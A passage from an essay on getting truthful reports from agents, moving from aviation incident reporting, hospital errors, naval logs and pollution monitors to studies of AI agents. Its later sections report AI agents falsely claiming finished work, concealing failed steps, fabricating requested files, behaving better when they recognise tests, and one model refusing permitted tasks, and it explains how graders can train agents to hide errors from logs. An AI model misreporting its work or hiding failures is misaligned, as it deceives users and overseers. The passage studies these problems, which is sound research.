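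The receipt matters if the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way. It can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot sent the report within ten days and meets some further conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and didn't reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years.

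NASA doesn't protect reports of accidents and crimes. It forwards them to the authorities with the names attached.

Unlike a simple discount for confession, this scheme lets a pilot report without increasing his chance of punishment, because a report to NASA tells the FAA nothing about him. The report also protects him if the FAA finds out anyway. If a suspension would cost him $10,000 and he sees a 5% chance of detection, the receipt is worth $500 to him for perhaps half an hour's writing, so even a selfish pilot should send the report.

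This protection keeps the principal from knowing whom a report is about. That hardly matters if the problem is a misleading chart, which misleads every pilot equally. But it would make the scheme useless to the director, who has to know that her own warehouse will open late. She can offer her manager the same waiver but not anonymity, so the manager has to trust her promise in a way that a pilot doesn't have to trust the FAA.

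The system receives tens of thousands of reports a year, but NASA cautions against using them to measure safety, because people choose whether to report and those who do aren't a representative sample. If 900 pilots report straying from their assigned altitude, and no two reports concern the same incident, then it happened at least 900 times, but it could have happened 1,000 times or 10,000. A rise in reports doesn't show that flying has become more dangerous either. If the FAA bought software that detected altitude errors automatically, more pilots would file reports to get receipts, even if they made no more errors than before.

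The counts also can't prove that the system prevents accidents. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved as well. The best evidence for the system is in the individual reports, since a single credible account of a confusing chart is enough reason to check the chart.

### When more reported errors are a good sign

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Amy Edmondson (1996) studied medication errors in eight hospital units and found that error counts can be misleading. She expected better-led teams to make fewer errors, but the units whose nurses rated their managers higher had higher rates of detected errors. The highest rate was about ten times the lowest. A second researcher, who didn't know the error rates, then visited the units and ranked them by how openly staff talked about mistakes. His ranking closely matched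 the ranking by detected errors.

Edmondson's explanation is that nurses under approachable managers admitted more of their errors, while those who feared blame hid theirs. In a hypothetical hospital, one unit makes 30 errors in six months and its nurses disclose 24 of them (80%), while another makes 60 and its nurses disclose 12 (20%). If the hospital rewarded low counts, it would reward the second unit, which made twice as many errors, and teach nurses in the first to stop reporting.

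Eight units are too few to settle the matter. The open units may also have treated sicker patients, who need more drugs and so give nurses more chances to make a mistake. To tell whether a unit makes more errors or just reports more of them, a hospital would need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on nurses' reports, such as blood tests that reveal an overdose. If reported errors rise while overdoses fall, staff are probably becoming more candid, but if both rise, they are probably making more mistakes.

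### Whether protection excuses carelessness

Critics object that if a confession cancels the penalty, people will take less care, as the companies in Kaplow and Shavell's analysis would. Pilots are a special case because carelessness can kill them, so they have a strong reason to be careful even if the FAA never fines them. The warehouse manager lacks that reason because he is in no physical danger when customers' orders fail to arrive.

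The usual answer is to punish subordinates for some causes of a setback and not others. Bad luck, such as the software vendor's bankruptcy, clearly shouldn't be punished, but an honest error is harder to judge. The safety researcher James Reason recommended asking whether another person with the same training could have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. If so, the director should change the circumstances, for example by adding a second check before anyone signs a test certificate. If the manager knowingly signed a false certificate, the director should punish him whether or not he confesses, though perhaps less if he does. The FAA similarly waives penalties only for inadvertent violations, and its five-year condition keeps a pilot from relying on the waiver repeatedly.

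Distinguishing honest mistakes from misconduct is only useful if the agent can tell in advance how his own case will be classified. The manager who put off the trial for six weeks might call it a misjudgement, and the director might call it neglect. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that she will fine him £20,000 for misconduct, reporting the delay costs him £6,000 on average. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, she would have to threaten him with a further £18,000 for silence. That is much less than £60,000 but still substantial, and it grows each time she punishes somebody for what he believed was an honest mistake. She can reduce it by writing down examples beforehand, or by letting someone with no stake in the project decide the doubtful cases.

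Even then, protection leaves the worst cases hidden. In the earlier example, twenty of a hundred projects failed, twelve through bad luck, six through poor effort and two through misconduct. If managers trust the director's promise and disclose all twelve unlucky failures and five of the six caused by poor effort, but neither case of misconduct, the disclosure rate rises from 0.5 to 0.85, and the share of good reports that are true rises from 0.89 to 0.96. Three failures remain among the 83 good reports, including both cases of misconduct. The promise doesn't cover misconduct, so it gives the managers responsible no reason to disclose it, and the director will have to find those cases from evidence they didn't supply.

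## The view that principals should check records instead of trusting reports

If the software vendor sent the log of every trial run to the director as well as the manager, the director would learn of a failed trial the same evening, whatever the manager wrote in his Friday update. A false test certificate would no longer protect him. Supporters of auditing think principals should build arrangements like this and worry less about making agents honest. The evidence can come from an instrument, an inspector or another employee, as long as the agent being checked didn't write or choose it.

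### Logs and courts martial in the Royal Navy

In the age of sail, the Admiralty in London couldn't watch its captains, who were often at sea for months. Captains made most of their money by capturing merchant ships, and battles were dangerous. A captain who avoided a battle could blame the wind. Allen (2002) argues in *The British Navy Rules* that the British systematically beat the French because their navy's rules gave captains better incentives to fight, and that superior ships or training can't explain the British victories.

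Some of those rules produced independent records. According to Arjun's LessWrong summary of the paper, lieutenants had to keep detailed logs, which the Admiralty could compare with the log of the ship's master, who was in charge of navigation. The captain couldn't remove either officer. Lieutenants recorded the weather, the ship's course and any incidents, and had to deposit their logs at the Admiralty every year, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Navy Board, Lieutenants' Logs*. Tes' *Captain's log* describes the collection of more than 5,000 logs that survive from 1673 to 1809.

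The weather entries mattered because they tested a captain's most likely excuse. If he claimed that a calm had kept him out of a battle, his story would hold up only if two other officers had recorded the same calm. Suppose each would falsify his log for the captain 30% of the time. If they decided independently, both would do so only 9% of the time. But officers who had lived together for months, and were perhaps all glad to have missed the battle, wouldn't decide independently. A lieutenant's log also often arrived with a letter from his captain certifying that the lieutenant had complied with the regulations (Royal Museums Greenwich, 2019). This gave the captain some power over an officer who was supposed to check on him.

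A captain who lost his ship couldn't hide the loss, but he could misrepresent its cause. One of Arjun's readers commented that such a captain automatically faced a court martial, and surviving records fit this. National Archives records show that in September 1694 the Navy tried John Ward, captain of HMS Cambridge, for losing her in extremely bad weather in the Straits of Gibraltar. The court acquitted him. The records also show that the Navy tried the gunner, the master and the second lieutenant of HMS Lumley Castle that month over her loss in the same straits, and cleared the gunner and the master.

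When every captain who loses a ship is tried, being tried isn't an accusation. This gives innocent captains less to fear and stops guilty ones from using friends at the Admiralty to avoid trial. A file from 1917–1920 in the National Archives contains a proposal to hold an enquiry first and court-martial only those who seemed culpable. This would have meant fewer trials, but facing one would have suggested guilt. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Nelson and Court Martial Tradition* (1929) accepts a trial for a lost ship as natural but criticises the Navy's older habit, which Nelson ended, of trying captains over trivial incidents in battle.

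According to Arjun, the ratio of ships captured or destroyed in the wars of 1793–1815 was five to one in Britain's favour, and thirty to one for the largest warships. It is impossible to say how much the logs contributed, because the Navy also used prize money, half pay for officers ashore and the threat of execution for failing to fight. Arjun's readers pointed out that Britain also had a bigger naval budget and more experienced sailors, and that the French Revolution had purged many capable officers.

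*Rum, Sodomy and the Nash*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, dismissed Allen's theory as a just-so story. Allen replied that he had tested the theory, since it also explained why privateers (privately owned warships) lacked these rules and why naval officers, unlike army officers, couldn't buy promotion. Most of the rules also disappeared after steam engines arrived and captains could no longer blame the wind. This is fairly good evidence that the Navy adopted the rules because it couldn't observe its captains, but weaker evidence that the rules won its battles.

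### China's pollution monitors

China provides a cleaner test because it changed who produced the record and little else. *Strategic Capture Of Monitors* (2026), a set of slides on pollution control research, describes how cities used to report their own number of "Blue Sky Days", on which pollution stayed below an official cutoff. Ghanem and Zhang found that suspiciously many days fell just below the cutoff. Between 2013 and 2015, the government built about 1,500 automated monitoring stations in 367 cities.

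Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the fact that cities automated their pollution monitoring on different days. They tested whether reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, changed suddenly on the day of automation, a method called regression discontinuity design. Traffic, factories and weather also affect PM10, but they are unlikely to change abruptly on that particular day in one city after another. In 654 such comparisons, reported PM10 rose by 35% on average, and the increase lasted.

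If the air had not become dirtier, the old reports left out about a quarter of the pollution, since they showed 100 when the true reading was 135. Manipulation is a more likely explanation for much of the increase than new instruments reading higher than old ones, because faulty instruments wouldn't produce a cluster of readings just below an official cutoff.

The size of the jump varied among cities. This made the underreporting more harmful than a uniform understatement, which the government could have corrected by adding 35% to every figure. The American Economic Association, which publishes the study, notes that the estimated change was positive in more than 70% of cities and statistically significant in 33 of those. A single correction would have been unfair to the honest cities and too lenient with the worst. Beijing had made a similar mistake in 1958, when it discounted exaggerated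 harvest reports and still overestimated the grain supply.

Residents had relied on the false figures too. After automation they searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests they would have protected themselves earlier if they had known how bad the air was.

### How often to check

Automated monitors check everything, but a director who has to send an inspector can check only some claims of success. She needs to know how many she must check to make lying unprofitable.

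Suppose an agent's work has failed. He gets *W* if he claims success and she accepts it, and *c* if he honestly admits the failure. If she checks a false claim, she always discovers the truth, and he loses *S*. Let *a* be the probability that she checks. A false claim is then worth (1 − *a*)*W* − *aS* to him on average. Honesty pays if *c* is at least that much, which means that

*a* ≥ (*W* − *c*)/(*W* + *S*).

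With *W* = 10, *c* = 4 and *S* = 10, she must check at least 30% of claims. Without a penalty (*S* = 0), she must check at least 60%. The table shows the minimum rate for other values of *c* and *S* when *W* is 10.

| Loss if caught (*S*) | *c* = 0 | *c* = 4 | *c* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Treating an honest failure better can reduce checking as much as a harsher penalty for concealment does. The director can lower the checking rate from 0.3 to 0.1 either by raising the penalty from 10 to 50 or by raising the payoff for admitting failure from 4 to 8. The second option is kinder, but the agent then gains only 2 more by succeeding than by admitting failure, so he has little reason to work hard.

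Checks that miss some false claims have to be more frequent. If an inspector spots only half of the false claims, the minimum rate doubles, from 0.3 to 0.6 in the first example. Without a penalty, the rate would have to be 1.2, so even checking every claim wouldn't keep the agent honest.

Checking also uses up the time that delegation was meant to save. If eighty of a hundred projects succeed, every manager is honest, and the director checks 30% of the reports of success, she makes 24 checks. If each takes two days, she spends 48 working days confirming good news.

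A principal who checks records will be tempted to stop, because once the threat of a check has made everyone honest, each check finds nothing and skipping the next one seems harmless. Crescenzi (2013) compares a lender who can commit to checking with one who can't. If she can commit, then under the best contract she takes all the borrower's wealth if she catches him lying.

If the principal can't commit to checking, some lying will continue, just as some concealment continues despite whistle-blowers in Marinovic and Varas's model. If a check costs the director £2,000 and discovering a false claim saves her £20,000, 10% of claims of success will be false. If a check cost only £400, that would fall to 2%. Records that are cheap to check, such as automatic readings or the transcript of an AI agent's work, therefore make reports more trustworthy even if the principal can't promise to look at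 them. A principal whose checks are expensive can make them automatic, as the Navy did with its trials, or have someone else choose the projects to be checked by lot.

### Which reports to check

Economists first worked out the theory of costly checks for loans, where the agent is tempted to invent bad news rather than hide it. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, modelled an investor and a firm with a project. Only the firm can see the project's return, unless it pays to have the return verified. In the best contract with fixed rules for checking, the firm either pays a constant sum and nobody checks, or reports a low return and is audited.

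Suppose a borrower has promised to repay 60. If his project returns 80, he pays the 60 and keeps 20, and the lender doesn't need to know the exact figure. If it returns 40, he declares bankruptcy, an auditor confirms the shortfall, and he repays less. If nobody audited low returns, the borrower with 80 would declare 40 too.

Townsend's lender checks reports of failure because the borrower gains by making them, but the warehouse manager gains by reporting success, so the director should check reports of success. If she audits only managers who admit to trouble, she misses the false claims and makes honesty more unpleasant. Suppose the time and embarrassment of an audit reduce an honest manager's payoff for admitting trouble from 4 to 1. The director must then check claims of success at a rate of 0.45 instead of 0.3.

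Principals should treat claims about the cause of a failure separately from reports that it happened. Like Townsend's borrower, the Babylonian agent who swore that robbers had taken his silver stood to gain from his report, because that excuse cancelled his debt. A captain who blamed the weather for the loss of his ship was in the same position. A director who forgives bad luck should accept the manager's word that the trial failed, but check his claim that the vendor was responsible.

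Townsend also showed that checking only some low returns can leave both sides better off than checking them all. A borrower who would lose everything if caught will be honest even if a check isn't certain, and each check avoided saves money. If penalties could be made severe enough, the probability of a check could fall almost to zero. By the formula above, the director could check one claim in a hundred if the loss were 590.

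Duncan and Nolan (2014), in *Disputes, Debt and Equity*, reach a different conclusion when the two sides may dispute a report. The prospect of disputes favours limited penalties and counts against random checks, even if the lender can commit to them. The warehouse example suggests one reason for caution. If an inspector misread the log of a successful trial, an honest manager would lose his 10 and another 590. Few people would accept a job on those terms, however rare the checks were.

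### When the auditor takes the agent's side

A principal who relies on an audit has to trust the auditor instead of the agent. In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole analysed an organisation made up of a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The supervisor may find proof of what the agent has done, and the agent can bribe him to hide it. The principal can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the agent would pay to hide it.

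In the example with a 30% audit rate, a manager gains 10 if his false claim passes and loses 10 if it fails, so he would pay an auditor up to 20 to ignore it. If the director raises his loss to 50, she can check a third as often, but he would now pay up to 60. A heavy penalty that seems to save on auditing therefore also requires a larger reward for the auditor. A large reward is dangerous, however, if the auditor can forge evidence against an honest manager.

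An inspector who depends on the manager for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even without a bribe, so the director should choose and pay him herself. The Navy took a similar precaution when it stopped captains from removing the officers whose logs might contradict theirs.

Automation leaves fewer people to bribe, but somebody still has to buy, install and maintain the equipment. *Strategic Capture Of Monitors* found that new collusive ties formed in China after a reform of pollution monitoring, and traced the effects through procurement to under-reporting. The accurate readings that followed automation may therefore not last unless somebody also checks the monitors.

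A second record helps if different people control the two records. The Admiralty's regulations of 1861 required officers to enter every loss of stores in an expense book, make sure that the ship's log also mentioned it, and note the log entry in the expense book. To hide a theft, an officer would have needed both books to agree.

### What the agent's own report still adds

A log of the trial run shows that the software failed on 3 September. It doesn't show that the manager expects the repair to take until March, that the vendor's best engineer has resigned, or that a simpler system would be enough for the first six months. The director delegated the project partly to get this kind of judgement, and no inspector can recover it from the log. Records are also poor evidence of intentions. The dates show that the manager put off the trial for six weeks, but not whether he was lazy or was waiting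 for a better version of the software.

The manager's report can also reach the principal before there is any record to check. For example, he may hear in August that the vendor is in difficulty, weeks before the trial. Once there are records, he can tell her which ones matter. A warehouse project might produce thousands of pages of invoices, test results and delivery notes, and a manager who points to the relevant page saves her more time than an auditor who samples pages at random.

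A principal who compares reports with records learns about the manager as well as the project, and can even estimate a disclosure rate, the share of failures that managers admit. Suppose managers report ten failures and ninety successes across a hundred projects. She checks thirty of the ninety reported successes at random and finds three false. That suggests about nine of the ninety are false, so the managers admitted ten of about nineteen failures, a disclosure rate of about 0.5. The estimate is rough, since finding three false claims in thirty is compatible with a true disclosure rate anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.8, but it improves with every year of checks.

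Asking for a report also makes concealment easier to prove. If the director relied only on the vendor's log, a manager who ignored a failed trial could say he never read it. But if he has to state every Friday whether the latest trial passed, he must either report the failure or put his name to a claim that the log contradicts.

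## What AI agents report when their work is incomplete

Because AI agents leave transcripts, researchers can measure how often the agents report a setback, which is rarely possible in companies and hospitals. Several teams have measured this without giving the agents any reason to hide a failure.

### Tasks that no agent could complete

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) tested 11 language models on 200 tasks that no agent could complete as asked. The paper later appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference. In a typical task, the user asked a question about a named document, but the researchers had disabled the tools for opening it. They also removed any wording that explicitly pressured the agent or warned it not to invent an answer.

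They call the behaviour they were looking for upward deception. Their definition uses a function Φ that returns 1 if a task appears to have succeeded and 0 if it appears to have failed. Let *g* be the user's goal, *τ* the full record of what the agent did, and *R* its final report. Upward deception occurs when

Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*).

Since Φ can only be 0 or 1, the definition applies when the report describes a success but the record shows a failure. It doesn't mention intent, so it also covers an agent that wrongly believed it had succeeded. But in some runs the log shows that the agent had registered the failure. One agent searched for the dose of a drug, logged "Dose found: None", and then gave the user a specific dose anyway.

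GPT-5, itself one of the 11 models, judged whether each response disclosed the problem. The table shows how often the models, which were in use in 2025, failed to disclose it.

| Obstacle | What counted as concealment | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for opening the file disabled | Not reporting that the file wouldn't open | 63% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi K2) |
| File lacks the information needed | Answering without saying so | 76% | 55% (Llama 3.1) | 90% (Kimi K2) |
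| File unreadable, but a similar one is beside it | Using the similar file without saying so | 54% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1) | 90% (GLM-4.5) |
| No tool for downloading the file | Not reporting the failed download | 72% | 30% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (Llama 3.1 and a DeepSeek model) |
| File doesn't exist online | Not reporting the failed download | 61% | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (a DeepSeek model) |

None of the models was honest in every situation. Llama 3.1 almost never passed off a similar file as the one the user wanted, but it kept quiet about nearly every download that failed because the download tool was missing. GPT-5 always reported when the file didn't exist, but it concealed 72.5% of the failures caused by the missing tool.

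When the file didn't exist, some agents wrote one themselves and presented it as the download. This happened in 45% of cases on average. Guo and colleagues used a lenient standard, counting a fabricated file as honest if either the file or the report hinted that it was synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote such files but labelled them, so its rate was zero.

The wording of the tasks accounts for some of the concealment. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one choice from a list, which left little room to report that a file wouldn't open. When Guo and colleagues dropped this requirement for three of the models, concealment fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. In a separate test, they told the same models not to guess and to report any problem, which cut concealment on the file-reading tasks by 33 to 48 percentage points, but the models still concealed 25–50% of failures. Users can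 therefore get more candour by asking for it and leaving room for it in the answer, but they can't rely on getting it.

The benchmark measures only how often agents disclose their failures. On average, they disclosed about a third of them, excluding the tasks with a similar file, where the score covers only one kind of concealment. The benchmark can't show how often a report of success is true, because every such report in it was false by design.

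### Reviews that agents could have finished

Smyth and colleagues tested agents on long but feasible work. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks: auditing the security of a billing service (100 files), reviewing a company's infrastructure settings (100 files), deciding whether a payments program is ready for release (221 files), checking a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files), and planning a software team's next round of work (519 files).

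Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three software tasks. The eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own command-line programs, as they would for a customer, and could hold all the files for any task in memory at once. The prompts were neutral and asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review, which gave it an obvious place to mention unread files.

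Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then classified the reports from those 774 runs. In 409 of them the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, in 213 it did not mention the gap, and in 152 it admitted the gap. The 622 reports that did not admit the gap, 80.4% of the 774, were misleading.

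Agents admitted no gap in 988 reports, and in 366 of those runs the agent had touched every file. A user who receives such a report can therefore put the chance that the review was complete at 37%. The trust formula gives the same answer with *f* = 0.679 and *d* = 152/774, or about 0.20. Before reading the report, the user would have put the chance at 32%, so she learns very little from the agent's not mentioning a gap.

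| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs in which the agent admitted the gap | Chance that a review with no admitted gap was complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 51% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 33% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 15% | 37% |
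| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 4% | 23% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 10% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 0% | 15% | 0% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol completed about the same share of reviews, but Opus 5 reported 41% of its gaps and GPT-5.6-sol only 5%. When a report mentions no gap, the review is therefore more likely to be complete if it came from Opus 5 (52%) than from GPT-5.6-sol (42%). The likelihood is slightly higher for Claude Fable 5 than for Opus 5, even though Fable 5 reported a smaller share of its gaps, because it left fewer reviews incomplete.

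In these figures, every untouched file counts as a setback that the agent knew about. That assumption is reasonable because the agent's tool records show what it opened, but an agent may lose track of those records during a long task.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it, so the false claims did not come only from agents overlooking a few files. Agents still made false claims when Smyth and colleagues required them to share the work with subagents.

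Other agents softened the bad news. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments program. This was true, but compiling a module doesn't require reading it, and the agent had never opened 85 of them. An honest report would have been only a sentence or two longer. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 reported in another run that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and described 113 unread ones as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

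The 37% figure overstates how many reviews were complete, because an agent can touch a file without reading much of it. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines. Only about 220 of the 988 reports, or 22%, came from runs that covered every line that Smyth and colleagues could measure.

Counting the untouched files required no judgement, but classifying the reports did. Smyth and colleagues collected eight verdicts on each of the 774 incomplete runs, and all eight agreed for 91.1% of the runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed the work was complete or merely failed to mention the gap, and either would make the report misleading. The judge is therefore consistent, but it could still consistently rate some phrases too harshly or other Claude models too leniently.

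### Whether the unread files mattered

An agent that skips files might still find everything important. To test this, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each task. In the infrastructure task, for example, they switched off the automatic response to a fraud alarm. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when all the evidence had appeared in their tool results, and 1.8% when some or all of it had not.

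Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects. Those that didn't mention a gap in their review missed 42.0%, and those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%, about 1.8 times the rate for complete reviews. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, partly because admissions were more common in the proof task, where the defects were harder to spot. But these agents at least warned the user that something might be missing. Agents missed 1,702 defects in all, 993 of them (58%) in reviews with misleading reports.

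Even the complete reviews missed almost a third of the defects, so reading a file isn't enough to find them all. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a flawed proof and asked it to sign the proof off. In some runs it restated the flawed step correctly, without mentioning the change, and approved the proof. It also claimed that every step had a justification, although the flawed step had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one on the page. If so, its report was false because it had missed the flaw rather than concealed it, and asking it to be more candid about its failures wouldn't have helped.

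The high failure rate is partly due to the study's design. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files with scattered evidence, because real software projects look like this and because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its developer. They warn against generalising the rates to all agentic tasks.

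The rate at which agents disclose their failures may generalize to easier work better than the rate at which they fail, although reporting also varied strongly between tasks. Most reports of success on easy work would be true even if the agent never admitted a failure, because it would rarely fail, like the manager who fails one time in twenty.

### Developers' own tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, includes a test of whether the model points out flaws in data analysis. Anthropic gave the model a dataset and a small body of code to analyse it with. Either the data had a planted flaw, such as missing values, or the code handled the data badly, for example by recording broken measurements as zero. Opus 5 identified the problem in every case, as did Anthropic's earlier models Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

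Opus 5 scored perfectly on Anthropic's test, but when it left a review incomplete in OverclaimBench, it admitted this only 41% of the time. The errors in Anthropic's test were obvious, and Opus 5 hadn't made them, so pointing them out only made its work look more careful. In OverclaimBench, it had to admit that it hadn't done everything the user asked, which would make its work look worse. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that Opus 5 will report obvious flaws in material it receives, but weak evidence that it will report its own shortcuts.

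Anthropic also runs an automated audit of the agent's own conduct. It puts each model through about 3,200 simulated investigations, and another model scores the behaviour. The measures include false claims that a task is complete and failures to disclose bad or lazy work. But the scores, which go up to 10, reflect severity as well as frequency, so a user can't convert them into a disclosure rate.

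The audit is more useful for comparing models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model from September, and reports that this model is less likely than previous ones to falsely claim that it has completed a task. If the difference holds outside the audit, OverclaimBench's result for Fable 5 may be too pessimistic for Fable 5.1. But the card also reports that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to state something it knows is false when it judges the falsehood to be fairly harmless.

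According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours that appear in coding work. The three GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. In findings printed in Anthropic's Opus 5 card, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Opus 5 distinguished real usage data from synthetic copies with 95% accuracy. The institute warned that good results in its tests might therefore not carry over to real use. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, argues that Anthropic underestimated how well an earlier model recognised tests. It adds that the evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Models may also have recognised OverclaimBench as a test,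 although its prompts looked like ordinary requests. If they did, and this made them more honest, they mislead users more often in real work than they did in the benchmark.

The Opus 5 card also contains some evidence that models can internally track when they are inventing something. Anthropic examined transcripts that its monitors had flagged as concerning, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In some transcripts, the descriptions indicated that the model represented a claim as a fabrication while stating it. The transcripts came mostly from an early version of Opus 5, and they can't show how often this happens because Anthropic chose them for being suspicious.

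### Complaints in real coding sessions

Logs of real use avoid the problem of artificial tests. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs of 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents between September 2024 and April 2026. A language model searched each log for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass removed episodes that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two human reviewers checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% of them genuine.

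Agents reported their own work inaccurately in 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,640. Typically, the agent said that it had added a feature or that a test had passed, and the developer replied that the code still didn't work. In 27.56% of these cases, the agent had also broken one of the developer's explicit rules, for example by reporting that a condition the developer had set was met when it wasn't.

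The 22.58% figure is the share of complaints that involved false reports, not the share of sessions or reports that were false. The 3,640 episodes came from at most 18% of sessions, since some sessions may have had several. But developers can complain only about false reports they notice, and some fix the problem without comment.

The logs also can't show how many agents knew their reports were false. Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause in about half of these cases. An agent that writes a faulty feature and says it works may not have tested it. That report is still misleading because it presents untested work as finished, but the agent may not have known the feature was faulty.

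Agents seldom disclosed problems unprompted. Of the 1,504 episodes of all kinds with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.49% and corrected itself in only 2.99%. The method exaggerates this difference, because when an agent discloses a problem before the developer objects, there is usually no episode to count.

Over time, developers objected less often per message, but inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the episodes. That share can grow even while false reports become less common. For example, if episodes fell from 100 to 60 and false reports fell from 20 to 15, the share would rise from 20% to 25%. When Tang and colleagues looked at code-editor agents and command-line agents separately, the rise wasn't statistically significant in either group. Command-line agents had a higher share of inaccurate self-reports (26.66% against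 20.36%) and became more common in the later months, which may explain part of the overall trend.

### Why the rates differ

The figures from Guo and colleagues and from OverclaimBench are shares of failures, so they are close to the disclosure rate. Both show that most agents admitted only a minority of their failures. The two results don't show whether agents became more or less honest between 2025 and 2026, because one benchmark used broken tools and fixed answer formats and the other used tedious work and free-form reports. Anthropic's data-analysis test concerns flaws in other people's work. Tang and colleagues measured the share of developers' complaints that were about false reports, which depends as much on how often agents annoy developers in other ways as on how often they report falsely.

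The coding logs also miss most false reports about work that developers take on trust, though they capture those about work that developers try out at once. A developer who asked for a new button finds out within a minute whether it works, but a user who asked for a review of 240 proofs would have to open the transcript to learn that the agent had read only one.

The best way to learn how accurately agents report in ordinary use would be to check a random sample of their reports against the transcripts. Yang and colleagues came closest to this when they examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in more than a third of them. But they counted even a long report with a single false detail, so their figure doesn't show how often the main claim of success was wrong.

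For a long task whose result the user can't easily test, OverclaimBench is probably the better predictor, because it used recent models, realistic software and work that the agents could have finished. She can estimate how often a report of success is true by combining its disclosure rates with the failure rate on her own tasks. If 10% of her tasks fail, 90% of the reports of success would be true at the lowest disclosure rate in the table (GPT-5.6-luna) and 94% at the highest (Claude Opus 5). If half her tasks fail, the figures drop to 51% and 63%. She would gain more by learning how often an agent fails at her kind of work than by choosing the model with the highest disclosure rate.

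## Whether rewards explain AI agents' false reports, and whether training can correct them

The agents in OverclaimBench had nothing to gain by claiming that they had read every file. The prompts contained no threats or promises, and nobody pays an AI agent for finishing a task. If rewards explain the false reports, the agents must have received those rewards during training.

Much of that training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One explanation for false reports is that graders reward work that looks finished, so models learn to make their work look finished. A rival explanation is that false reports are errors, or habits the model picked up in settings where claims of completion were nearly always true.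 Developers need to know which is right, because better graders won't help much if the agent has lost track of what it did.

### Graders who see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out how rewards could teach a model to hide failures. They studied training in which people compare pairs of attempts and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In their main example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics chips. The evaluator sees only a log of the installation, and the agent can add a short instruction that keeps error messages out of the log.

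Suppose a skipped installation is worth 0 to the user, a failure he can see −5, and a hidden failure −6, because he wastes time before discovering it. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. If she assigns probability *p* to a hidden failure, she values this log at −6*p* and a log with an error message at −5, so hiding a failure earns a better score if *p* is below 5/6. Even an evaluator who was 80% sure of a hidden failure would teach the agent to hide failures. If a hidden failure were worth −10, she would only need to be more than 50% sure to prevent this.

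Her estimate may be right when training begins. But once the agent has learned to hide failures, failures lie behind many more of the silent logs, and she has to become more suspicious for her estimate to stay right. Lang and colleagues show that the problem would disappear if she reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved, which they consider unrealistic.

They also prove a more general result. Let *J* be the average true value of an agent's work and *J*obs its average value as it appears to the evaluator. The two differ by her average overestimate *E*⁺ and her average underestimate *E*⁻:

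*J*obs = *J* + *E*⁺ − *E*⁻.

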